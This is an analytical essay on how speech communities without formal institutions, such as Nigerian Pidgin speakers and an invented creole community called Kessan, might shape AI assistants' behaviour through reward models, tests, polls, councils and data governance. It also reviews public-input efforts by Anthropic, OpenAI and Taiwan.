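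### A reward model that takes account of the variety

The developer can avoid the dilution by giving the reward model a group label along with the two answers. The model then learns a separate gap for each group, so neither group outvotes the other. For Pidgin speakers the gap is the logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2 in favour of A, and for everyone else it is about 0.85 in favour of B.

But when a stranger writes to the assistant, there must be a way to determine which score it should follow. Most customers, unlike the annotators, haven't told the developer what they speak, so the developer must ask them or guess.

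A guess about which customers speak Pidgin has to be surprisingly accurate to be useful. Suppose 2 percent of customers are Pidgin speakers, and a program correctly flags 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the others. In 1,000 customers it flags 18 of the 20 Pidgin speakers and 49 other people, so only 27 percent of those flagged are Pidgin speakers. If the flagged customers share the annotators' preferences, about 46 percent of them prefer A, and the company would still please more of them with B. A pleases more of them only if over a third are Pidgin speakers. This is the same threshold as before, because the probability that a flagged customer speaks Pidgin replaces the group's share of the votes in the calculation. If the program wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, 65 percent of flagged customers would be Pidgin speakers and A would be the better answer.

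In Lagos the share of Pidgin speakers is far higher, and a message written in Pidgin is good evidence about its author. Identifying Pidgin speakers is harder when a model is used worldwide, or when they write to their bank in English. A developer could also condition on the language of the message rather than the identity of the person. That requires less guesswork, but it misses customers who write in English and would still hear *mumu* as a Pidgin speaker does.

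OpenAI's 2025 rules show how awkward it can be to guess what a user wants from how she looks or writes. In one example, a user appears on video in traditional dress and asks for dinner recipes. The model should ask which cuisines she likes, because inferring them from her clothes would be presumptuous. In another, a user types "yooooooooo" and the model should answer in kind, since a formal greeting would ignore the tone. If a customer opens with *How far?*, an ordinary Pidgin hello, replying in Pidgin might match her tone, or it might presume something about her. The rules are stricter for speech, where the model should not change its accent during a conversation unless the user asks.

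The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on using memories, earlier conversations and information from tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) calls it the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or revealing private information, and should use that knowledge silently or naturally where it can. Silent adaptation makes conversation smoother, but a woman who does not know that the assistant has classed her as a Pidgin speaker cannot correct it. A setting she can see and change would be better, though it brings back the problem of what the default should be for people who never open the settings.

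Withdrawal is a little easier here than with pooled comparisons. The company can stop using the Pidgin label at run time, and if the developer built the assistant to allow it, the assistant will fall back on the general scores, which favour B.

### Tests written by speakers

To write a test, speakers describe a situation and say which answers would fail. For example, a customer writes *I don forget my password again* ("I've forgotten my password again"), and the assistant fails if it calls her *mumu* ("fool"). In a second test, a user might ask what *mumu* means, and the assistant would have to explain it plainly, so that the company can't pass the first test by banning the word.

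Tests preserve more context than comparisons do, because whoever writes a test can specify who is talking to whom. But they miss whatever nobody thought to test. Even if a model passes 50 cases drawn at random from the situations that matter, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, an assistant that handles 10,000 such conversations a day could produce 600 insults daily.

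A developer can drop or rewrite a test overnight without retraining the model, provided it has not trained the model on the tests. But a test does not change a model by itself. The developer can release the model despite a failure, so speakers gain a say only if the developer has promised to delay the release in that case, or at least to publish the score.

### Rules the assistant looks up

The company could also keep the speakers' rules in a database. When a message arrives, a program searches for relevant entries and adds them to the model's instructions before it answers. An entry can be a full paragraph with the reasons, the exceptions and the 70–30 vote, so in theory this method loses less of the speakers' judgement than the others.

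The paragraph's effect on the model is less certain. Mukherjee and Mathew report that such methods have had moderate success but often fail in new situations and don't override a model's underlying cultural defaults. An entry about *mumu* may not help with *olodo*, another word for a dunce, if nobody has written an entry for it. The entry also doesn't affect a separate filter that doesn't read the database.

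Retrieved text may also lack authority. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, documents and search results had no authority unless someone higher in the chain of command granted it. The company in Lagos would therefore have to instruct the model to follow the speakers' database, and could delete that instruction at any time.

The main attraction for speakers is that they can withdraw a rule by removing its entry, and the next reply will no longer use it. This suits norms that may change quickly, such as those about machines that tease people. It also makes it urgent to decide who may remove an entry, because in a community without an institution, nobody's request to delete a rule clearly counts as the community's.

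### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The project, called Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Researchers removed duplicates, kept the statements with broad support and rewrote them as instructions that begin "Choose the response that". They then trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, which overlapped with it by roughly half. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and did about as well as the other on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This was an early demonstration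 that statements from the public could be used to train a model.

The selection of statements worked against small communities. Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote and favours statements that every group supports. A statement's score is roughly the product of the groups' levels of support. If two groups of 500 each support a statement by 80 percent, its score is 0.64. If one of those groups includes 20 Pidgin speakers who all reject the statement, while the other 480 members still support it by 80 percent, the score falls only to 0.61. The 20 would have a real influence if Polis treated them as a separate group, but it is unlikely to do so if they vote like the other 480 on everything except one word.

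In the vote, the statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities was kept out of the constitution because the two opinion groups disagreed about it. A method based on common ground tends to leave out anything that one group needs but another resents.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

In February 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour, and said that it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. *Collective alignment* (2025), a larger account it published that August, reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants never saw the Model Spec, but each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 requests, gave reasons and wrote criteria for judging the answers.

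To compare participants' views with the rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranker about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI admits that the ranker interprets the Model Spec in its own way, partly because its developers had already trained it on human preference data. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the rules.

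The company tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model proposed changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked them against what people had written. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated version missed this. The automated version also has the dilution problem, since a rule that satisfies 2 percent of participants and irritates the rest lowers overall agreement.

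OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It did not show participants the final wording, so they had no chance to say whether it matched what they meant. It was also less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranked rules.

All participants had to read English, though they could write their reasons in their own language. Their countries of origin included Aruba and Trinidad and Tobago, where creoles are widespread, but a country of origin doesn't show what someone speaks, and the responses of a few people from Aruba would have had little effect on the total anyway. The study focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI left disagreement to future research and raised the possibility of several sets of defaults for different perspectives, which would help speech communities more than anything in the first round.

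The Model Spec of October 2026 doesn't give the public a larger role in deciding. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI still writes the document, so public input remains evidence that the company weighs. One passage that Mowshowitz quotes says the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The passage concerns individual users, but it is also useful for communities, because a reward model's prediction of what Pidgin speakers would choose is not a decision they have made.

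### Taiwan's alignment assemblies

An alignment assembly is a public deliberation about how AI should behave or how governments should regulate it. Taiwan's digital ministry held one in March 2024. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers, and about 450 people discussed online fraud in small video groups. A law passed that summer adopted some of their ideas, including stricter checks on who pays for advertisements, but the assembly did not produce training data.

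A talk in SayIt, an online archive of Taiwanese speeches and meetings, describes a plan closer to what Pidgin speakers would need. Indigenous nations would control what goes into a translation model, including the norms for "the acceptable way of addressing each other". They would set the agenda on Polis and meet in workshops, and the model would then be fine-tuned on the whole discussion.

Training on the whole discussion could preserve reasons and dissent that a clause or a vote leaves out. It also gives the engineers considerable discretion, because a transcript contains jokes, mistakes and opinions that people later abandoned, and the engineers have to decide which remarks the model should learn from. The talk states an aim but gives no results. Taiwan officially recognises 16 Indigenous peoples and has a cabinet-level council for them, so the plan builds on institutions that speakers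 of most creoles don't have.

None of the three efforts consulted, as a group, a speech community without institutions. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted individuals, some of whom may well have spoken AAE or a creole, but neither company sampled people by language variety or reported these speakers' answers separately.

### Datasets that record who the annotators are

Researchers can report a group's ratings separately only if the dataset records who gave each one. *PRISM* (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their profiles. The profiles include age, religion, ethnicity and proficiency in English, but not which variety of English a person speaks. If a Nigerian rated an answer badly, the profile wouldn't show whether they judged it as a Pidgin speaker or as an English teacher.

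Meta's *Community Alignment* dataset (2025) is much larger, with nearly 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Many of the requests have judgements from at least ten people, which shows how far they disagree. The dataset uses the countries' national languages, plus English. OpenAI also released the data from its 2025 study for other researchers to use.

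*AfriHate* (2025), by Shamsuddeen Muhammad and colleagues, comes closest to what the company in Lagos needs. It covers 15 African languages, including Nigerian Pidgin, which has no accepted academy. Native speakers who knew the local culture labelled social media posts as hateful, abusive or neither, and the researchers released each person's labels as well as the combined result. The labels drew on speakers' knowledge of what words mean, but the researchers chose the three categories and did not include one for affectionate teasing. The posts were also written by people rather than machines. Annotators could judge how a post using *mumu* sounded to them, but they did not decide what a bank should do about the word.

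### Too few annotators

Even the best dataset depends on finding people to do the work. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) argues that developers can now extend models to new languages much faster than anyone can recruit people able to judge the results. Africa has 2,144 languages by one count, and a major benchmark covers 64 of them. To judge open-ended answers, evaluators must be able to read the language and also recognise what is rude, unsafe or merely odd. Many languages have few people who can do this, and companies often pay data workers badly.

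Nigerian Pidgin has perhaps 100 million speakers, so many people understand *mumu*, but companies have hired and trained too few of them to judge models. Money could fix that. A creole with 5,000 speakers is also limited by how few people could do the work. If one schoolteacher labels all of its data, the labels will reflect her personal dislikes rather than the community's norms.

A small community has few annotators, so it would usually do better to use their time on tests and written rules than on filling a reward model's dataset. Suppose the company has twelve annotators and each judgement takes two minutes. Collecting 50,000 comparisons with five opinions on each would take every annotator nearly 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Collecting five opinions on each of 300 tests would take every annotator about four hours.

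Developers are also tempted to use a model instead of people to judge examples. If the model was trained on judgements from a pool with 2 percent Pidgin speakers, it will repeat the majority's view while appearing to offer an independent judgement. Active learning, in which a program selects the examples whose labels would improve the model most, is a better way to save labour because people still supply those labels. But such programs often pick examples about which the model is uncertain, so if it is confidently wrong about *mumu*, people may never be asked to label examples containing the word.

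Mukherjee and Mathew criticise hiring that ignores a language's dialects, and they would turn the companies' language specialists into "semantic engineers", who write the rules instead of labelling posts to a quota. This would make better use of scarce knowledge and give the specialists a real part in interpretation, but they would still be employees whom the company picks and pays.

### Recording disagreement

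Suppose 20 Pidgin speakers judge two of the assistant's jokes, and ten of them call each joke insulting. The ten who object to the first joke are the ten speakers over 50, while those who object to the second have nothing obvious in common. Both jokes average 50 percent. From the individual labels, the company can see that the first joke offends older customers, so it should probably drop that joke. The second may just be ambiguous and need a clearer example.

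The company should keep every judgement together with its reason, the setting, the date and whatever the annotator has agreed to reveal about herself. It should also show annotators some items twice, because if the same woman calls a joke harmless on Monday and insulting on Thursday, part of the apparent disagreement between annotators is noise.

A model can learn from such records without reducing them to a majority view. *Jury Learning* (Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict how each individual annotator would label a comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men with certain backgrounds, and the system outputs the verdict it predicts that jury would reach. When people who moderate online communities chose the juries, about 14 percent of the verdicts changed. This method makes the choice of whose view counts visible, so others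 can criticise it. Someone must still make that choice, and a jury of twelve predicted Pidgin speakers includes no actual speaker who could object to the prediction.

Detailed records can also put annotators at risk. If only one of them is a gay man in Port Harcourt, a spreadsheet that lists age, city and sexuality next to each label identifies him, and in Nigeria he could be imprisoned. The company can publish only broad categories, let people leave questions blank, and store sensitive answers separately or not at all. It will then know less about how gay speakers hear a joke, and should say so in the record instead of assuming that they hear it as the average annotator does.

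## The three mechanisms applied to one community

The following case is invented. Kessan is an English-based creole with 400,000 speakers on one island and another 300,000 abroad, mostly in London and Toronto. The island belongs to a larger country that works in English and has never given Kessan any official status. Kessan has no language academy, but the local university has a language unit with three staff, who are writing a dictionary. A popular radio station has recorded elders telling stories since the 1970s. Two rival associations, one in London and one in Toronto, both say they speak for Kessan people abroad, although they have only about 5,000 paying members between them.

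A foreign developer is building a voice assistant for the island's clinics and banks. The developer has to decide whether the assistant replies in Kessan, which words it treats as slurs, and whether it may imitate the speech of elders. The most disputed word is *drifwud* (driftwood), the islanders' name for people who have emigrated. On the island it is mostly a joke, but many emigrants take it to mean they no longer belong.

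### Whether the assistant replies in Kessan

The developer would probably ring the language unit first. Lent and colleagues recommend starting with experts, but warn that a developer who talks only to them will probably miss what everyday speakers think. They also found that what creole speakers wanted from technology depended largely on whether the society uses several languages, how well people speak the prestige language, and how far society accepts the creole. On that basis, people in Kessan's hill villages who speak little English probably want replies in Kessan, while a nurse in Toronto may see no use for them. The unit can explain this in an afternoon and choose a spelling for text messages. But its staff would gain work if Kessan replies went ahead, and nobody has asked them to decide for other speakers.

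Data sovereignty would leave the decision to whoever holds the recordings. The radio station could withhold its archive, and the assistant's Kessan would be worse without it. But the station knows no better than the unit whether people want the replies. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), a national survey, found that 11 percent of respondents opposed using public text or recordings to build technology for regional languages. If Kessan speakers are similarly divided, the station would override the opponents by consenting and most of the others by refusing.

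A deliberative poll suits this decision better, because replies in Kessan have drawbacks that people may not have considered, such as more mistakes at first. But it also has a weakness, because it consists of direct questions from strangers. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro et al., 2025) describes the closest real project to this one, a partnership between Google and the University of Western Australia. Aboriginal English grew out of forced contact with English speakers and has no agreed written form. Its speakers often find direct questions awkward or offensive, and Indigenous people have been known to agree with a non-Indigenous questioner without fully understanding the question.

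If Kessan speakers have a similar habit of agreeing, they will say yes to a survey that asks whether the assistant should reply in Kessan. The organisers could instead play two recordings of the same call to a clinic, one in each language, and ask people which they prefer. Since each user can switch languages, the poll only needs to settle the default.

### Which words count as slurs

A slur list can become outdated, as Meta's did in Kenya. In January 2024 Meta listed the Kikuyu word *tugeges* as a slur because people had used it in the 2022 elections to insult the intelligence of Kikuyu voters. In early 2025 its software removed a Facebook comment that used the word about a politician's supporters, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal. The case reached the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. According to the Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using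 a Designated Slur*, many Kenyans had by then come to use *tugeges* for anyone who votes out of blind loyalty. Meta took the word off its list after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it.

Kenya has institutions that Kessan speakers lack, but those institutions did not give Meta one clear answer. The government's cohesion commission said in 2023 that it had no plans to ban the word. In 2024 it warned that the word was hurtful and dehumanising, but left it off its list of hate speech. A national coalition on content moderation did not consider the word hate speech. An academy for Kessan might therefore have disagreed with other bodies about *drifwud*, or given an answer that was two years out of date.

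The language unit can still tell the developer where *drifwud* came from and who uses it. Data sovereignty contributes almost nothing here, because nobody holds the word and everyone can hear it on the radio. A poll can show how people on the island and abroad regard the word, but if the developer combines the two groups, the majority view can depend on whether it counts speakers or users. Suppose 30 percent of islanders and 70 percent of emigrants think the assistant should never say *drifwud*. That is 47 percent of all speakers, but if emigrants sending money home make up 60 percent of the assistant's users, it is 54 percent of users.

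It should report the two groups separately and give the emigrants' views the most weight in deciding what the assistant itself says, because the word is about them. This fits the Oversight Board's advice in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022). The Board asked Meta to explain publicly how it compiles its slur lists for each market, and doubted that Meta could make nuanced lists without regularly consulting the minorities whom the slurs target in each country.

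A poll is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new word. It is better suited to settling general principles, such as whether the filter may block a word used between friends. Small panels of the people each word targets could then apply those principles, and every entry on the list should have a review deadline.

### The speech of elders

Copying the voice of one recorded woman requires permission from her or her family. A majority of Kessan speakers cannot give it for them, so a poll is the wrong method. Developers have ignored this requirement before. *AI for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026), a guidance paper from the First Peoples' Cultural Council (FPCC) in British Columbia, reports that Meta released synthetic voice models for four Indigenous languages in Canada without the speakers' knowledge or permission. According to the paper, Meta built them from recordings scraped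 from the organisation Faith Comes By Hearing, apparently against its terms.

Families can also lose control of recordings that an elder made willingly. *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024) reports that in 2020 Ray Taken Alive, a citizen of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, asked the Lakota Language Consortium for recordings of his late grandmother, a fluent elder who had worked with it for years. By his account, its linguist said he could not share them without a grant. Taken Alive began posting lessons his grandmother had taught him, and received a notice of copyright infringement. The consortium says on its website that it is working to transfer ownership of its language data to the tribes. But the tribe banned the consortium from its lands in 2022, and in 2024 the tribal council voted to sue for the recordings. A Kessan grandson would have no council to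 support him.

A speaker's consent does not remove every danger. The people who recorded their voices for *Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq, and Maliseet* (2025) volunteered and received fair pay, but the researchers warn that criminals could use such voices for impersonation, especially in communities with little experience of the technology. A caller who sounded like someone's aunt and asked for a bank code would fool many people on the island.

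The developer may also want a voice that sounds like an elder without copying a particular person. No family can license such a voice, so the question should go to the poll, after elders have had a session of their own. The language unit could make the imitation more accurate, but people may still not welcome it. Hutchinson and colleagues urge care over assistants that "sound Indigenous", because they could re-enact Indigenous people's subservience to non-Indigenous customers. On an island where the young are expected to fetch things for the old, an assistant that fetches bank balances in an old woman's voice might offend people for a similar reason.

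### Comparing the three

The costs in this table are rough assumptions, made only to compare the mechanisms.

| | Language planning | Data sovereignty | Deliberative polling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is authorised | The unit's staff, by their university, to describe Kessan | The station and the speakers' families, over their own recordings | Nobody; the participants are a sample |
| Who is left out | People who don't write Kessan, and most people abroad | Everyone whom the station never recorded | People whom recruiters can't find, and very small minorities |
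| Kind of answer | A spelling, a definition or a label | Yes or no, with conditions | Percentages and reasons, before and after discussion |
| Cost | $40,000 a year for another linguist | $20,000 for a lawyer, plus fees to speakers | $250,000 and nine months |
| Revising or refusing | A new edition every few years, which anyone may ignore | The holder can refuse, but can't easily undo the training of a model | A new poll; participants can refuse the product only if that is an option |
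| Decision it suits | How to write the replies | Whether to copy a recorded elder | The default language, the principles for slurs, and imitation of elders in general |

Polling does more than the other two mechanisms, but it ends after a weekend. Someone then has to check that the developer's rules match what the participants decided, and respond when the developer wants to change them.

### A combined design

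Much of the published guidance on participatory language technology covers how to involve people, and some covers whether to build anything. Petti, Claus and colleagues, in *COACT*, divide a project into planning, fieldwork, development, deployment and maintenance. They want the people concerned to decide together during fieldwork, before development starts, whether to build the technology. They also want a clear agreement, preferably in writing, about who owns the data. They note that most participatory AI projects still inform or consult people without sharing control, and that developers often deal with intermediaries instead of those most affected.

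This is good advice, but Petti and colleagues drew it mostly from published research in English and have not yet tried the whole roadmap on a project. They also give little guidance on the problem Kessan speakers have. Before people can vote on whether to build the assistant, someone has to decide who may vote, and a developer can seek local approval only if somebody is in a position to give it.

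For Kessan, a foundation with no stake in the assistant could commission a poll of 120 people on the island and 120 abroad. Nearly everyone on the island speaks Kessan, so recruiters could sample addresses there at random. Abroad, they would have to find speakers through meeting places and personal networks. The participants would first discuss whether they want the assistant, using briefing material that the developer did not write. They would then discuss the default language, the principles for slurs and the imitation of elders.

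At the end they would elect a council of nine from among themselves, five from the island and four from abroad. The council would check that each rule's wording matches the decision behind it, publish the votes and the dissent, and sign an agreement with the developer. It could suspend a rule for three months if something went wrong, but only another deliberation could replace the rule. It could not license anyone's recordings, which would stay with the station and the families.

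Speakers must be able to dismiss the council, which is difficult without a list of voters. One solution is to let any 2,000 speakers demand a vote by a new panel of 101 speakers, chosen as randomly as possible. Either diaspora association could probably collect 2,000 names. But its members would make up less than 1 percent of Kessan speakers, so on average fewer than one of them would sit on the panel, as long as recruiters abroad did not find panelists through the associations. An association could therefore force a vote without controlling the result. If 60 percent of speakers wanted the council gone, a properly random panel would dismiss it about 98 percent of the time.

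Complaints should be free, and people should be able to make them by speaking Kessan into a phone. Cunningham and colleagues want to oblige a system's owner to record, rank and deal with reported failures. Here the developer could have two weeks to answer each complaint, and 50 complaints about one word within three months could require the council to review it. Without such rules, a speaker might wait as long as the Kenyan user did.

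Complaints will still miss people who have given up. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which a system serves people badly, they stop using it, its owner receives fewer corrections, and the system serves them worse. So the council should also see how many callers hang up or switch to English.

The elders' recordings need further protection. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of how disability communities might govern their data, points out that a licence states a community's norms but cannot by itself monitor use, enforce the terms or provide redress. It suggests that data platforms log when and how people access the data and work with outside organisations that can help enforce the terms. The university could keep such a log for the radio station. The study also warns that consent means little when people accept ready-made options without discussing them. Families should therefore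 hear what the poll's participants thought of synthetic elders before anyone gives them a consent form.

### Whether the council is a convenient invention

A critic could fairly say that the whole procedure exists to produce a signature. Nobody could sign an agreement for Kessan speakers before the developer arrived. Nine people now can, and the developer can announce that the Kessan council has approved its product.

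Consulting a few community members can be a token gesture. In *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI labs, one practitioner recalled that earlier consultation had come down to "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people." Filling a board with community members is not enough either. When the Standing Rock council voted to sue the Lakota Language Consortium, all but one of the consortium's directors were Native. They may have been excellent directors, but the tribe had not chosen them to decide what happened to its elders' recordings.

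The Kessan council has a better claim than a board that the developer appoints, because the developer does not choose its members and other speakers can remove them. But the critic is right that most of the 700,000 speakers will have done nothing to authorise it. The foundation also has a good deal of influence that nobody voted for, since its staff would choose the recruiters, the moderators and the people who write the briefing. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies how such brokers, who connect communities with developers, exercise power through their decisions.

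The Australian project shows that a developer can adopt strong safeguards and still keep control. Before the funding was secure, the researchers asked Aboriginal scholars to advise them. An Indigenous-owned company designed the prompts for the recordings, and an Indigenous team was to erase anything culturally unsafe from the recordings before sharing them. These safeguards are better than those of most projects. But Google paid for the work and set its goal, and Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this precluded full Indigenous control. Under the research agreement, the parties would decide together how far Australian protocols on Indigenous cultural property should apply, but it is unclear from such a clause what happens if they can't agree.

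The Kessan agreement should state in advance that if the council and the developer disagree about imitating elders, the developer does not release the voice. The council should also have more power to refuse than to approve. It could refuse a use on everybody's behalf, but could approve only what the participants had discussed, and any speaker could still complain or withhold her own voice after an approval. A mistaken refusal of a synthetic elder usually causes a delay, while a mistaken approval releases a voice that nobody can withdraw. This reasoning fails where delay is dangerous, so the council should not be able to stop the developer from correcting the assistant's medical answers.

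With these limits, the council is still a manufactured representative, but it is much less convenient for the developer. The limits will also cause some inconvenience for its members. Hutchinson and colleagues were wary of forcing control onto community partners who are often overburdened and short of money. The foundation should pay the nine members for their time, and if speakers would rather not have a council, the participants should be able to vote against creating one.

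### Before the poll: abstaining

The poll will take nine months, and the clinics want the assistant now. The developer could leave Kessan out until it has the results. This would follow guidance from the Endangered Languages Project, which tells developers to be sure that a community actively wants a chatbot before they plan one. Carlson and Worrell (2026) asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about AI in their daily lives, and in *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* they object to the common assumption that everyone will inevitably adopt it.

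Some people want to be left alone. The Indonesian researchers heard from an official that speakers of Beilel had declined offers to revive their language. Only five pairs of siblings still understood it, barely, and they saw little practical use for it. Other people refuse because they value a variety. Basoah and colleagues found that some Black Americans felt protective of AAE and thought it should stay within their communities. Abstaining respects both kinds of refusal before anyone has to express them.

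It also does little harm where people are comfortable in the standard language. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) suggests that speakers of South Tyrolean German will simply use Standard German with language technology, and describes the danger to their dialect as remote, though not impossible. But the people in Kessan's hill villages don't speak English that well. For them, an assistant that falls back on English is already carrying out a language policy, as Cunningham and colleagues argue. Pava, Mullaney and colleagues add in *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* that people whose languages lack moderation tools are more exposed to abuse and misinformation online.

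Abstention therefore makes sense for the elders' voices, which nobody urgently needs, but is a poor choice for understanding a patient. A developer can respect a wish for privacy and still let the assistant understand her, provided it listens only when she addresses it and keeps no recording without her permission.

### Copying the standard language's norms

Alternatively, the developer could apply its English rules to Kessan. Engineers have already built and tested these rules, which would catch some abuse because Kessan, as an English-based creole, shares many insults with English. The developer would also avoid pretending to know Kessan's norms.

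But English rules would let *drifwud* through and might block ordinary teasing. They would also affect how people write. Lent and colleagues heard from creole speakers whose phones "corrected" their words into the prestige language while they were texting friends. Zaghouani calls the gradual replacement of a dialect's features by standard ones "prestige drift", and says people may not notice it in any single exchange. If each round of editing replaced 5 percent of the distinctive Kessan words in a text, about 60 percent would remain after ten rounds ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The developer could at least measure this by asking speakers to choose a list of such words and counting them in the output of each new version of the assistant.

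English norms are good enough for keeping a PIN secret, but they are a bad guide to courtesy, and the developer should not use them to rewrite anybody's Kessan.

### Provisional rules

The remaining option is to adopt temporary rules only against harms that an outsider can recognise. The assistant would have to give correct medical doses, keep secrets, refuse to help with extortion, and never copy a real person's voice without permission. Few Kessan speakers would object to these rules, which cover the mistakes most likely to put someone in hospital or empty their bank account.

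The line is less clear in practice. "I'll kill you" can be a threat or something cousins say to each other every day, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. A narrow list also leaves people unprotected from slurs for nine months. And temporary rules tend to stay, particularly if they suit the company that wrote them.

For doubtful words, the developer could adapt the Oversight Board's recommendation in the Kenyan case that Meta give people a chance to change a post that might break its rules. If someone dictates a message containing *drifwud*, the assistant could mention that some people find the word hurtful and ask whether to send it. The developer would still be making a small judgement about Kessan, but the user could overrule it.

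Provisional rules are the best of the three options as long as they expire. The developer could publish them in both languages and commit to a twelve-month limit. During that time, the assistant would understand Kessan but answer in English unless the user asked for Kessan, and it would not use any elder's voice. If no poll took place within the twelve months, the assistant would stop speaking Kessan but still understand it, which would give the developer a reason to hold the poll on time.

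The poll might also end in a refusal. Suppose 65 percent of participants want no machine to speak Kessan, while most of the other 35 percent are older villagers who would use one at the clinic. The developer should drop the synthetic elders, which nobody needs for medical care, and stop offering Kessan for entertainment and advertising. But a villager who speaks no English has a strong interest in understanding what the clinic tells her, and her neighbours' wish to keep the language among themselves does not cancel it. If the clinic can put a Kessan-speaking nurse on the phone, both interests can be met. If it can't, the assistant should answer her in Kessan.
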